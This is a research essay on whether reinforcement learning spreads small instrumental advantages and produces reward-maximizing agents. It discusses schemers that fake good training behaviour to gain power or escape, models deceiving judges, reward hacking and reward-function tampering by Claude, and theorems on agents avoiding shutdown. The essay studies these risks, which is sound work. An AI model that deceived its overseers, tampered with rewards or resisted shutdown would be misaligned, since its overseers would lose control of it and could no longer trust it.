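Researchers can test whether a small reward advantage makes a behaviour spread by removing the advantage and repeating the run. Lyu and colleagues did this in four runs with the same starting model, judge and random seed, rejecting one pattern by rule. When they blocked the pattern that had spread first, a different one spread, 10 or 20 steps later than the first had. When they blocked the pattern the judge accepted most often, which was not the first to spread, the pattern that had originally spread did so again. The reward thus determined which pattern took over.

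To stop its models mentioning goblins so often, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured creature words and also filtered such words out of the training data. If later models mention fewer goblins, either change could be the reason.

Repeating a training run with different random seeds can show whether a behaviour spread by pure chance. A behaviour with a real reward advantage should usually become more common in every run, while drift makes a behaviour more common in some runs and less common in others, as happened in Geodesic's simulations with two equally good actions. But a phrase that accompanies careful work would also become more common in every run, so repetition can't show whether the phrase itself increases the reward.

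To isolate the behaviour's own effect on the reward, a researcher has to insert or remove the behaviour without changing anything else. In the running example, this would take about 12,000 episodes, the same as for the agent that asked half the time. When a reward model gives the scores, the test needs far less data, because the researcher can score an answer, change one word and score it again. OpenAI's comparison was similar, but it used different answers to the same task. Answers that mentioned goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, and the reward may have favoured the playfulness. Replacing "goblin" with a plainer word and scoring the answer again would show how much the word itself changed the score.

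The same test would help with a habit whose cause is less clear. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do a sum while behaving as if it had searched for something. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and its rate was 11.0 per 100,000 responses in GPT-5.2 and 35.2 in GPT-5.4. They classify it as reward hacking, which implies that something in training favoured it. A reward that gave slightly higher scores to answers that included a web search would explain it, since opening the browser to do a sum would earn the higher score with almost no extra work.

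The threefold rise fits that explanation, but it would also fit a habit that spread through reused training data, as the goblins did. OpenAI could check by having its reward models score the same sums with and without the browser call. If the scores were equal, it would have to look for the cause elsewhere in training.

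## Would training produce an agent that weighs every advantage for itself?

In every calculation so far, a useful step spread only if it earned more reward during training or accompanied something that did. An explicit maximizer, a system that represents an objective and chooses actions by comparing how well they serve it, can take useful steps that training never rewarded. If it aims to finish jobs, it will ask for extra computing time the first time it can, like the agent described earlier that couldn't make requests during training. There are two main reasons to expect training to produce such a system. A general search procedure copes well with varied tasks, and a model that understands how people score it can outscore one that does what they intended.

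### Search as a solution to varied tasks

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A system can get good results without doing this. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle because its designer searched for a shape that would. A trained network may work like the cap, or it may run its own search, which would make it a "mesa-optimizer". Training produces a mesa-optimizer's objective, but that objective may differ from the reward.

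They expect search to be most useful when tasks vary a great deal. They measure optimization in bits, where one bit halves the set of policies still in the running. Suppose there are N kinds of task, each needing a completely different policy, and training can supply P bits in total. It spends f(x) of them on building a searcher that adds x bits of its own to whichever task it meets, and divides the rest among the N kinds. Each task then gets

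(P − f(x))/N + x

bits. Improving the searcher pays until one more bit of search costs N bits of training. As an illustration, let f(x) = x² and P = 10,000. With 10 kinds of task, the best x is 5, and search supplies 5 of the roughly 1,000 bits that each task gets. With 100 kinds, search supplies 50 bits out of 125. With 200 kinds or more, all the training should go into the searcher.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable simplifications. One of these, that the tasks have nothing in common, matters a great deal for instrumental steps. If asking for extra time helps with all N kinds of task, training has to instill that habit only once, just as it has to instill search only once. The model therefore gives little reason to expect search when the same step helps with every task, and more reason when the useful step differs from task to task.

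A program that searches for a way through any maze can also be shorter than a list of every turn through one long maze. Hubinger and colleagues argue that training biased towards simple solutions might therefore produce the general maze-solver, even if the training used only one maze.

Other conditions make search less likely to develop. Some tasks don't need it, since simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly. Developers in 2019 typically used far more computation to train a model than to run it, which favours doing the work in advance and storing the results as heuristics. A penalty on running time has the same effect. Training also proceeds by small changes that each improve the score, and a search algorithm may not improve it until a large part of the algorithm is in place. But a model that can store intermediate results can search for longer, and language models now do this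 whenever they write out their reasoning before answering.

The convergence proofs described earlier can't settle whether training produces systems that search, because they cover tabular policies, which learn each situation separately and so can never be mesa-optimizers. Hubinger and colleagues also assume that search gives a system a coherent objective, though they grant that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for one.

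### The training game

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, Cotra imagines a company that trains one powerful network on a wide variety of difficult tasks, such as software development and novel-writing, and has people judge the results. These people have biases and blind spots, so an answer that merely looks good sometimes scores higher than an honest one. A model that works out what the judges will reward, which Cotra calls playing the training game, will then score higher than one that always does what its designers intended.

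In her appendices, she argues that the usual remedies would change how the model plays this game but wouldn't stop it from playing. If better-informed people check the judges' work, the model can try to please the best-informed people the company could plausibly employ. If the company discovers a deception and lowers the reward afterwards, the model can aim for the highest reward after all revisions. Even a model with some other, longer-term goal has a reason to seek high reward, since that makes future models more likely to resemble it.

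More varied tasks could make things worse. On a narrow set of tasks, a model may lose little by following simple rules that worked before. On a diverse set with many tricky cases, Cotra expects a model to do better by working out how to maximize reward in each episode, and she expects this advantage to grow with the share of unfamiliar situations. Her argument is close to the one about N, and the general procedure here is an understanding of the scoring.

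Cotra considers the reply that honesty may be easier for a network to learn than deception. She accepts that this could decide which policy training produces if the honest one earned almost as much, but she expects it to earn significantly less. Her argument therefore needs a large margin. The running example doesn't have one, but the margin that matters here is between two whole policies, and a policy that exploits a thousand small opportunities could earn much more than one that exploits none.

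Another reply is that a model may learn early, while its judges can still catch it, that using tricks is wrong, much as children learn not to steal. Cotra doubts that this lesson would last if deception were consistently rewarded. She also points out that a model has read a great deal about reinforcement learning before its own training by that method begins, so it is less impressionable than a child. Some researchers add that gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of a network's parameters, has generalized better than theory predicted. Cotra answers that gradient descent has been surprisingly good at producing models that earn high reward, and that the danger lies in cases where bad behaviour earns high reward.

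She says she would change her mind if researchers could predict how a model would fail to use an ability it was rewarded for using. For example, they might show that a model can recognize red, reward it for using that ability, and correctly predict that it would approach purple objects instead. They would have to do this in many domains. Some results described earlier partly meet this standard. Softmax policy gradient predictably favours a common action over a rare one that earns slightly more, especially when the margin is small. But these results come from toy problems and small networks, and they concern slow learning more than a lasting preference for the wrong thing.

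*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes a related argument about goals. A policy with misaligned goals would behave well for as long as it expected its supervisors to penalize anything else. It would earn high reward, so training would reinforce the misaligned goals along with the good behaviour, as it reinforced the useless announcement of careful work in an earlier example. But training would equally reinforce an honest goal that led to the same behaviour. In Geodesic's model of motives, whichever goal is more common at the start then tends to prevail.

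### One check, many small steps

An explicit maximizer can work out which small steps help, whereas direct reinforcement has to teach a policy each one separately. Suppose that 500 kinds of situation come up equally often, and that in each one a different small step raises the success rate by 0.02. If the policy starts with a 1% chance of taking each step, and each step gets an update in only one episode in 500, the policy needs about 1.35 million units of time to reach the point where it takes a given step half the time. It would need 2,700 units if that situation came up in every episode.

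Now suppose that the policy can also check which step would help, and that this check always finds the right one. The check gains 0.02 in every episode, so it needs only the original 2,700 units to become common. It also works in a 501st kind of situation that never came up in training.

The check works this well only if the agent can tell which option is better. Suppose its estimates of the two success rates are each off by about 0.05, with independent errors in every case. It then rates asking as better than not asking in 61% of cases when the true margin is 0.02, and in 50.1% when the margin is 0.0002. Such an agent weighs every advantage for itself but takes the smallest ones hardly more often than chance. It could do better by reasoning, as Tarsney's agent does, that extra computing time can only help, because this doesn't require estimating how much it helps.

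### The price of extra reasoning

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examines one kind of explicit maximizer, which he calls a schemer: a model that performs well in training to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. He estimates about a 25% chance that a model would be a schemer if it were somewhat above human level, pursued goals coherently, understood its situation, and were trained with standard methods on long and varied tasks.

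Carlsmith takes some comfort from the extra reasoning a schemer must do. It has to work out why scoring well serves its long-term goal and check for opportunities to escape, and both may lower its score. Schemers could have simpler goals, though, because so many goals would motivate scheming that training could produce a very simple one. Carlsmith guesses that the disadvantage of extra reasoning substantially outweighs the advantage of a simpler goal, because any capable model needs detailed concepts of honesty, human values and reward anyway. A simpler goal would simplify only how the model uses those concepts to guide its motives. But he adds that the disadvantage may be too small to matter compared with everything else that affects training.

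Suppose a model can write at most 5,000 tokens per job, and that raising this limit by 10% would raise its success rate by 0.02. A stray thought of 20 tokens uses up 0.4% of the limit, so it lowers the success rate by about 0.0008. By the earlier formulas, if the model had this thought in half its answers, a statistician would need nearly 8 million episodes to detect the effect. With exact gradients, plain policy gradient would take about 68,000 units to reduce the thought from half the answers to 1%, compared with 2,700 units for a habit that lowers the success rate by 0.02. Gradient descent does push against the thought from the beginning, but a run could easily end before the push had much effect.

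Developers can discourage a model from weighing every advantage. Carlsmith suggests putting models under more time pressure, making them reason in a form that people can read, and making real opportunities to escape harder to tell from traps. Penalizing length would also work. Suppose each token reduces the reward by 0.0001 and answers typically differ in length by 500 tokens. In a group where every answer passes, GRPO divides by a spread of 0.05, so leaving out the thought raises an answer's normalized reward by 0.04. In groups where some answers fail, the thought's effect on success changes the normalized reward by only about 0.002.

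The same test applies to reasoning about small instrumental gains. If considering a request lowers reward by 0.0008 and a useful request raises it by 0.02, then considering requests increases average reward as long as it leads to a useful one in more than one job in 25. If the agent can't make requests during training, considering them brings no gain, and training very slowly removes this reasoning unless it also helps in other ways.

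If a request helps with every job, though, the agent does best to make it without deliberating. Training would then favour the habit of asking over reasoning about whether to ask, although the difference of 0.0008 is too small to matter soon. Hubinger and colleagues likewise expect a time penalty to replace search with heuristics worked out in advance. Reasoning is still better when the right step depends on the details of the job.

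Comparing finished models also leaves out how training reaches them. Carlsmith treats arguments about the path of training separately from arguments about the final model, and asks whether gradient descent could turn an ordinary model into a schemer through small changes that each raise reward. He also notes that until a model understands it is in training, training penalizes any schemer-like goal that leads it to give up reward.

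If we treat whole dispositions as actions, as Geodesic did, the equations for competing actions suggest that the less the finished models differ in reward, the more the outcome depends on which disposition was more common at the start. By the earlier calculation for a slightly better method, if a disposition to plan earns 0.02 more than a disposition to follow rules, it gains on rule-following early in training only if it is already at least 83% as common. If planning earns 0.2 more, it only needs to be a third as common.

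### Theorems about trained agents

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), Turner and his colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They prove that in many environments, most reward functions make it optimal to keep one's options open. They left extending this result to learned policies for future work, and two later papers attempt it.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that agents needn't be optimal to tend to seek power. Suppose Pac-Man can die at once by meeting a ghost, or survive and reach either a cherry or an apple. If he values death at 10, the cherry at 5 and the apple at 0, he chooses death. Swapping the value of death with that of either fruit makes him choose survival. So for every assignment of values that leads to death, there are two that lead to survival.

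The settings of a decision procedure can be values, rewards or anything else that steers it. The procedure is retargetable if rearranging its settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. If n different rearrangements each do this, and no two of them ever produce the same settings, then at least n times as many settings lead to the second set as to the first. A procedure that always chooses death, whatever its settings, is not retargetable.

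The result is weak when one choice offers only slightly more options than another. Suppose one action can lead to any of 101 outcomes and another to any of 100 different ones. If every ranking of the 201 outcomes is equally likely, the probability that the best one is available through the first action is 101/201, or about 50.2%. Counting options therefore gives a strong prediction when a choice removes most options, as death does, but almost none when the gain is small.

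Turner and Tadepalli treat training as a decision procedure whose setting is the reward function. Their main example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player collects keys, swords and other items from many rooms, with rewards that give each kind of item a fixed value. DQN, an older training algorithm, explores too poorly to get out of the first room. No choice of these rewards makes its agent leave, so DQN isn't retargetable. A better algorithm might be able to explore three more rooms, one of which has a sword. If a reward makes its agent stay in the first room for the key, swapping the values of the key and the sword makes the agent leave. Turner and Tadepalli expect stronger algorithms to be more retargetable because they explore better. This fits the earlier finding that training can't reinforce what an agent never tries.

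They then explicitly speculate that a capable trained agent may optimize goals represented inside it, and that different rewards would produce different goals. In that case, most reward functions would train agents that seek power. They also note that their results don't apply if the agent's decisions aren't retargetable, and wouldn't be a cause for concern if its goals matched human interests.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, take account of what the agent learned in training. They call a goal training-compatible if the agent's behaviour in training was optimal for it. In the game CoinRun, for example, researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin always lay at the end, so reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level were both training-compatible goals. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went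 to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then imagine an agent in a situation it never met in training, where it can either shut down or go on. The values its goal assigns to the new states had no effect on its behaviour in training, so any rearrangement of them is still training-compatible. If shutting down is best under one goal, swapping the value of shutdown with that of a state the agent can return to repeatedly makes the agent prefer to go on, because it can collect the higher value many times instead of once. If there are n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. With nine states, this is 90%.

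The discount factor must be high enough for repeated visits to a state to count for more than one immediate visit. If the agent can stay in a state after reaching it, a factor of 0.99 is high enough for any state it can reach within about 460 steps.

Krakovna and Kramar list six simplifying assumptions.

- The agent learns a goal during training.
- Training picks that goal at random from the training-compatible ones.
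- There are finitely many states and actions.
- No reward is negative.
- The discount factor is high.
- The agent can't get back from the new situation to any state it visited in training.

The first assumes an answer to whether training produces an explicit maximizer. The second conflicts with Geodesic's results, in which the starting mix of motives largely determined which of the equally rewarded ones prevailed. The fourth matters because an agent that dislikes most of the states it can reach may prefer to shut down. Tarsney warns that results depending on substantial assumptions about goals or the environment give only limited support for instrumental convergence.

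The last assumption fails in the running example, because after the agent asks for computing time, it does an ordinary job like those in its training. We can still apply the idea of training-compatible goals. Suppose the agent never had the chance to ask in training, and its goal values a finished job at 1 and the request itself at some arbitrary amount between −0.1 and 0.1. If asking gives an advantage of 0.02, the agent will ask when it values the request above −0.02, which is true of 60% of such goals. If the advantage is 0.2, it will ask under all of them. Goals that training leaves open therefore matter much more when the advantage is small.

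### Thorstad's objections

David Thorstad has made the most sustained case against these theorems, raising five challenges in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) and developing three in a 2026 paper. He mainly objects to the strong claim that many intelligent agents would pursue power to a degree that permanently disempowers humanity. His first challenge is that the theorems concern something weaker, such as keeping options open or avoiding shutdown. He is right, but the weaker claim is enough for small advantages. An agent can routinely take a little more computing time than it needs without wanting to rule the world.

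Much of his challenge about amorality also doesn't apply to small steps. He argues that many theorems leave out moral understanding and motivation. An agent choosing between helping an old lady and mugging, insulting or murdering her has more bad options than good ones, but a moderately decent agent is hardly likely to choose a bad one for that reason. One could reply that a model may know what is right and still not be moved by it, but the better reply in this case is that requesting computing time, like charging a phone, seldom raises a moral objection.

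He also objects in his 2024 paper that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design the systems. Designers choose a reward with care, he argues, so it matters little that most possible rewards would lead to power-seeking. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith's earlier report, mentions a similar possibility, that training systems not to seek power in unintended ways might not be that hard for people who actively try, as evolution never did. Carlsmith still expects the incentives to seek power to show in the behaviour of systems that plan strategically towards problematic objectives. Cotra would reply that careful designers still reward what they mistakenly approve of. A simpler reply for small advantages is that designers may not try to train systems out of seeking them at all. They have good reason to train a system not to resist shutdown, but they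 may never notice that it asks for slightly more than it needs.

Thorstad objects that the theorems treat an agent as clever enough to overpower humanity yet model it with simple reinforcement learning, an objection Thorstad calls the wise fool problem. Turner and Tadepalli can answer that their result covers any procedure that chooses by the expected utility of outcomes, however sophisticated its reasoning. But Thorstad is right that their step from training to internal goals goes well beyond what they proved. That step needs a separate argument, and Hubinger and colleagues and Cotra have each tried to provide one.

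Both papers pose a puzzle in which engineers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of connected states that the agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Either agents would go there, which would give engineers an easy way to make them harmless, or a sensible agent would see that the states are all much alike. In the second case, the number of states doesn't matter, so the argument that agents avoid shutdown has no basis either.

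The best reply is probably to count outcomes separately only if the agent's goal could depend on the difference between them. Krakovna and Kramar already describe goals in terms of features of outcomes, before simplifying them to rewards for states. Counting sheep in a thousand slightly different ways might then count as one outcome, while the many things an agent could do outside Dreamland would count separately. This saves the argument but makes it depend on an assumption about which differences agents care about. The running example doesn't need such a count, because extra computing time is useful for raising the success rate from 80% to 82%, however many states it makes available.

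In his 2026 paper, Thorstad also calls rearrangements of an agent's values motivationally inert, because an agent acts on the values it has. Most rearrangements would lead it to avoid shutdown, but that doesn't show that it could easily have had one of them. He values helping an old lady at 1 and robbing her at −100, and he doubts that he could easily have had the reverse. He tests the original theorem, which he treats as representative of the rest.

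Krakovna and Kramar's version partly answers this objection, because it keeps the values that training fixed and rearranges only those that made no difference to the agent's behaviour. But it still assumes that every such rearrangement is equally likely, and a language model starts reinforcement learning with values for many situations it never meets there. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to cure cancer as quickly as possible and then suggested giving everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave moral reasons. An answer in conversation is weak evidence of what a model would do as an agent, but it suggests that the model's values for new situations are far from random. Its values for small steps may not be random either. Much of the text it learned from describes people asking for more time or money than they strictly needed, so it may well lean towards making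 such requests.

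## Why might training produce habits instead of a maximizer?

Policy gradient training adjusts a single network one batch at a time. It doesn't compare finished systems and keep the best one, which weakens the case for explicit maximizers, since that case rests mostly on how well they would score. The adjustments shrink as the rewards for the network's actions approach its average reward, and a collection of learned habits can reach that point long before anything like a maximizer develops. An agent made of habits would take the small advantages that its habits happen to cover and miss the others.

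### Reward as the size of an update

Alex Turner made the best-known version of this argument in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it earns a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without a finished task to a finished task without reward. This definition concerns only the agent's choices, so the agent needn't represent reward or search for it. Turner argues that policy gradient methods such as PPO probably won't produce a reward optimizer.

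Turner's main example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts trash in a can. He suggests calling the signal a "cognition-updater" instead of a reward, because "reward" makes people imagine something the robot wants. While the robot works, its network is presumably processing trash and cans, so the updates strengthen rules such as grabbing whatever looks like trash in the middle of its view. If the robot later learns that the button causes these updates, it could press the button itself, but training has strengthened only its decisions about trash. A robot that cares about tidiness even has a reason not to press the button, since doing so would reinforce button-pressing and less trash would end up in the can.

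In the running example, the push of about +0.2 after a successful request only scales the update. It carries no information about jobs, computing time or reward.

Turner first wrote in his essay that reward reinforces the computations that led to it. He corrected this in November 2022, because it isn't true of policy gradient in general, and now claims only that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations. The correction matters here because the update changes whichever weights would make the request more likely, possibly including weights that had little to do with the original choice. Training could therefore build up a computation that was barely active when the agent asked.

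Turner argues that training can reinforce the thought "putting trash away leads to reward" only if the agent already has that thought, and an early agent need not have it. If the trash were in a blue room, he says, the agent could just as well think that putting trash away leads to blue walls. He has since given up part of this argument. In *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, he points out that a language model has read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so it may think about reward from the first episodes. He now considers reward optimizers more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that reinforcement learning won't produce one spontaneously.

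As evidence, Turner cites an experiment in which Anthropic, an AI company, tried to lead its model Claude step by step towards altering its own reward function. Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials, or about 1 in 4,000. At that rate, a training run of a million episodes would still contain about 240 instances, enough to reinforce the behaviour if it earned much more reward. Turner also distinguishes this tampering from the hacks common in current models, such as hard-coding the answers to tests, which he regards as unintended ways of completing a task. He grants that nobody can yet reliably test why a model acted as it did.

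Even if Turner is right, his argument rules out only agents that aim at reward. An agent that aims to finish jobs and plans how to do so would still take every small advantage it could find, and his own essay describes agents that intelligently pursue tidiness. Concluding that training produces an agent made of habits requires a further claim about how goals form.

### How shards form and combine

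Turner and Quintin Pope made such a claim in a theory about people. According to *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, human values are influences on decisions that are formed by reinforcement and become active in certain contexts. When a friend smiles, for example, the brain's reward system strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to spend time with the friend or to tell a joke. The result is a shard that favours friendship in situations like the one where it formed.

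A baby that has enjoyed juice might develop a juice shard, which becomes active when it sees the bottle. Shard theorists expect most shards to concern things in the world, such as the juice, rather than the pleasant sensation or the reward. They say that shards "bid" for plans instead of choosing actions directly. If remembering the taste of juice has often led the baby to a plan that got it juice, the shard learns to bring up the memory at the right moment. A simple shard does no planning of its own, so it won't use a tactic that has never been tried. Several shards can be active together, so the baby may turn back and forth between the bottle and an interesting adult.

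The theory doesn't include a rule for combining the bids. In one simple model, each active shard adds to or subtracts from the log-odds of an action. Suppose that before training, an agent asks for extra time on 1% of jobs, which is a log-odds of −4.6. Training on programming jobs then forms a shard that adds 6 whenever a job involves code, so the agent asks on 80% of those jobs. If another shard, formed where raters disliked interruptions, subtracts 2 when a person has to approve the request, the agent asks on 36% of the programming jobs that require approval. When the job is to translate a contract, neither shard is active, and the rate stays at 1%. If the contract resembles code enough to activate the programming shard at three-tenths of its strength, the rate is 6%.

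The margin determined how fast the programming shard grew during training, but it isn't part of the finished agent's calculation. The agent asks for extra time on 80% of programming jobs, whether that time now adds 20 points to the success rate or nothing. On the contract, it almost never asks, even if extra time would add 20 points.

The agent's behaviour outside its training jobs therefore depends on what activates each shard, and the theory gives no way to calculate that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) mentions the CoinRun agent described earlier as a famous case of the right output for the wrong reason. Its behaviour looks like a habit applied in too many situations. But an agent with the goal of reaching the end of the level would have behaved the same way, so the example doesn't show whether the agent had a habit or a goal.

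Shard theorists expect some shards to develop from simple reflexes into ones that pursue a goal in many contexts. These can steer the agent away from situations that would activate other shards. For example, a health shard might keep a person out of the sweet shop, so the sweet-eating shard is never activated or reinforced. Over time, the more strategic shards would gain influence. The agent might therefore start with habits and still end up close to a maximizer, particularly if training is long.

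### Why refinement stops paying

Whether training goes on to produce a maximizer depends on how much reward one would add to what the habits already earn. A small change to the running example shows this. Suppose, as before, that the whole gain comes from one job in ten, where extra time adds 20 points to the success rate. Suppose also that each request reduces the reward by 0.001 because it uses up a step.

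An agent that never asks for extra time succeeds on 80% of its jobs, one that always asks succeeds on 81.9%, and one that asks only when extra time helps succeeds on 81.99%. Learning to judge when to ask therefore adds 1.99 percentage points for an agent that never asks, but only 0.09 points for one that always asks. The second gain is about 22 times smaller because an agent that always asks already gets most of the reward that would have favoured good judgement.

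By the earlier formula for two actions, a policy that starts out judging 1% of the time takes about 2,700 units of time to reach 50% if the alternative is never asking, and about 60,000 if the alternative is always asking. Noise makes this worse. Showing statistically that judging beats always asking would take about 2.9 million jobs from each kind of agent.

We can see the same thing in the updates. Once the agent asks on every job, its average reward is 0.819, which becomes the baseline. A success then gets +0.181 and a failure −0.819. The individual updates are still large, but over many jobs they cancel out. The agent could discover something better only by departing from its habit, which it now seldom does. Under GRPO, even these noisy updates mostly disappear once nearly every answer succeeds.

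It also matters which behaviour becomes common first. Judging takes more steps than asking out of habit, so it may well start out rarer. Suppose that the agent initially asks by habit on 1% of its jobs, judges on 0.1% and simply works on the rest, and that all three behaviours compete for the same probability. Asking by habit is better than not asking and ten times as common as judging, so it grows first. In an approximate solution of the update equations, judging takes roughly 30 million units to overtake it, even though judging earns the most from the beginning.

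With the natural policy gradient, judging would overtake asking after about 2,600 units. So the claim that habits crowd out a maximizer is much more convincing for plain policy gradient than for algorithms that correct for rarity.

The advantage of judging when to ask over always asking also grows if the penalty for each request rises. With a penalty of 0.01 instead of 0.001, always asking earns a reward of 0.81 and judging earns 0.819, a difference ten times as large as before. Training is therefore most likely to leave a habit unrefined when the habit carries a small penalty and is usually right, as is true of many small instrumental steps.

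### Does selecting for reward select a maximizer?

Many researchers reply that gradient descent moves a policy in whatever direction raises its reward, so if a maximizer would score higher, as Cotra argued, that is a reason to expect one. They add that training can produce a way of thinking that wasn't there at the start. Language models learned to use the meanings of words, even though a network with random weights has no thoughts about meaning for training to strengthen.

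Turner accepts that training can build new computations, but he points out that supervised learning gives the right output for every example, whereas reinforcement learning only scores what the agent happened to do. He also disputes the argument from selection. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then selecting for reward selects equally for reaching the goal and for reaching red things. He adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness but produced people who mostly don't try to maximize it. Critics answer that people do have a fairly strong wish for thriving grandchildren, so the comparison with evolution may be weaker evidence than Turner thinks.

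His more important answer is that whether a useful behavior gets selected depends on how strong the selection is and how it works. Wolves with rifles would leave more offspring, but wolves won't evolve rifles because no series of mutations leads there. Turner gives a similar case from games, in which a program could earn a million points through a glitch that takes 300 precise actions. Even if each action had a 50% chance, the chance of the whole sequence would be about 1 in 10⁹⁰. Training would therefore never select for the glitch, even though it offers the highest reward.

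A maximizer could develop without anything as unlikely as the glitch, because a language model can easily consider whether a request would help. But selection for doing so can be weak, and in the example above its strength is 0.0009. An argument from selection needs to estimate how much more reward a maximizer would get than an agent with the habits that training has already formed. Comparing the maximizer with an untrained agent gives far too high an estimate.

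Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher who laid out and assessed shard theory's claims in late 2022, gives selection more weight than Turner does. He agrees that agents don't always end up pursuing reward, but he expects fewer features to track reward perfectly as the range of training tasks grows. Agents that pursue an imperfect stand-in should then lose out to agents that represent the reward and pursue it directly.

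This argument works well against any habit that fails badly on some tasks, but less well against habits that fail slightly. Suppose an agent's habits earn as much as a maximizer on 95% of its tasks and 0.2 less on the other 5%, so the average shortfall is 0.01. A disposition to maximize that starts at 1% would then need about 5,400 units to reach one half. If the shortfall on those tasks were 0.02, the average would be 0.001 and the disposition would need about 54,000 units. Variety leaves few perfect stand-ins for reward, but it may leave many nearly perfect ones, which small margins remove only slowly.

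Chan is sympathetic to shard theory as a research programme and praises its ambition, but he isn't convinced that shards are the right level for describing an agent. Nobody has defined a shard precisely or given a procedure for finding one in a network, and he couldn't say how he would identify one in himself. He also doubts that trainers can reliably shape an agent's final values through the order and size of its rewards, as shard theorists hope. He cites small networks that learned different internal solutions to the same arithmetic task when only the random seed changed. He asked for a formal model and for experiments that look for shards in small trained agents.

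He also repeats a comparison by Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, who likens treating reward as the agent's target to Newtonian mechanics, and treating it as a tool that shapes the agent to general relativity. The simpler account is good enough in most situations. That seems fair for large margins, since both accounts predict that an agent will stop doing whatever makes it fail. But for a margin of 0.02 or less, the simpler account predicts that the agent takes the gain, while the other predicts that it depends on the agent's history.

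### Agents that learn to optimize within an episode

Turner's essay deals with training algorithms that have no model of the world and do no planning, but such an algorithm can still train a network that plans. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two options, only one of which gives reward, and the rewarded option changes from time to time. A network without memory learns to pick the option that was rewarded during training, and keeps picking it after a change until further training undoes the habit. A network that receives its own recent choices and rewards as input can learn, over many such changes, to switch when its usual choice has failed a few times, and it can then do so with its weights frozen. The same training algorithm has then produced a network that looks for reward within each episode.

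AI agents do long tasks during which they can read error messages, test results and replies from users, so they have plenty of feedback to optimize against. This is the most serious difficulty for inferring habits from the training algorithm alone. Turner conceded that training on a broad range of tasks might favour thinking about reward, since every task would reinforce it, while skills for particular tasks would be reinforced only on those tasks. He added that the same training selects just as strongly for agents that simply do the rewarded activities.

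But an agent that learns by trial within an episode still can't detect small advantages. It would need the 12,000 jobs calculated earlier, all in a single episode, to tell a success rate of 82% from one of 80%. If asking for extra time raised the rate from 20% to 80%, about 14 jobs would be enough. Such an agent would quickly exploit a large advantage that it never met in training, but it would treat a small one as noise unless it could reason out in advance that extra time helps.

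The learned procedure can also turn back into a habit. If it produces the same plan in nearly every episode, the running-time penalties discussed earlier favour a network that outputs the answer directly.

### Developers as a second optimizer

Even if updates fade, researchers who build reinforcement learning systems want high scores, so when a run levels off they change the learning rate, add exploration, choose harder tasks or replace the algorithm. These changes are a second round of optimization, aimed at reward or something close to it. If a system's habits miss available reward, researchers have an incentive to look for changes that would capture it.

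This reply is persuasive for shortfalls that developers can measure. On a test of 1,000 jobs, the success rate has a standard error of about 0.013, so a shortfall of 0.2 is obvious and one of 0.02 is barely detectable. The gap of 0.0009 between always asking and judging is too small for this test to detect, so developers would close it only by accident, for example when a change made for another reason also improves the agent's judgement. But they can act on many small gaps together. If an agent misses a thousand small gains that add up to ten points, the total will be measurable, and a method that teaches general planning might close the gap.

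Developers also don't want the highest reward regardless of how the agent gets it. A team that sees its agent exploiting the scoring will try to stop it, so the second optimizer sometimes pushes against maximization. Chan replies that a team that stops training when some other measure looks best is still selecting for a combination of reward and that measure. Turner thinks this selection is much weaker than training, because no gradient flows from the other measure into the network. Picking the best of 12 runs supplies at most about 3.6 bits of selection, in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. Both points seem right, and together they suggest that developers shape an agent's general competence far more than its attitude to a gain of one or two points.

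### What each kind of agent would do

An agent might also run mostly on habits but sometimes stop to work out what would help. This is probably the closest description of a language model that reasons before some of its actions. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* warns that predicting motives from selection leaves out the effect of reflection. An agent that reflected on its own conduct might notice that it asks for time on programming jobs but never on translations. It could then start asking on translations too, or stop asking altogether.

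The table applies the running example to all three kinds of agent. The bundle of habits matches the shard model above, so it asks for extra time on 80% of programming jobs and takes any unfamiliar step 1% of the time. The mixture has the same habits, but on one job in five it deliberates and does whatever a maximizer would do. The maximizer makes none of the estimation errors described earlier.

The last column assumes that a gain of 0.02 is available on some jobs but the agent has to look for it, and that looking lowers the success rate by 0.0008, as much as a stray thought did in the earlier example. As before, looking is worthwhile if more than one job in 25 has the gain. When the gain is rarer than that, a good maximizer doesn't look, so it collects fewer of these gains than the mixture does.

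| Kind of agent | A margin seen in training | A margin of a new kind | A margin that costs effort to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit maximizer | Asks on every programming job where extra time helps, and stops asking if it no longer does | Takes the new step the first time it is available | Looks on every job if the gain is present in one job in 10, and never if it is present in one in 100 |
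| Bundle of habits | Asks on 80% of programming jobs, whether or not extra time still helps | Takes the step about 1% of the time, or more if the situation resembles one where a habit formed | Finds about 1% of the gains, unless training has reinforced looking |
| Mixture | Asks on 84% of programming jobs while extra time helps, and on 64% if it no longer does | Takes the step about 21% of the time | Finds about one gain in five, whether or not looking is worth the cost |

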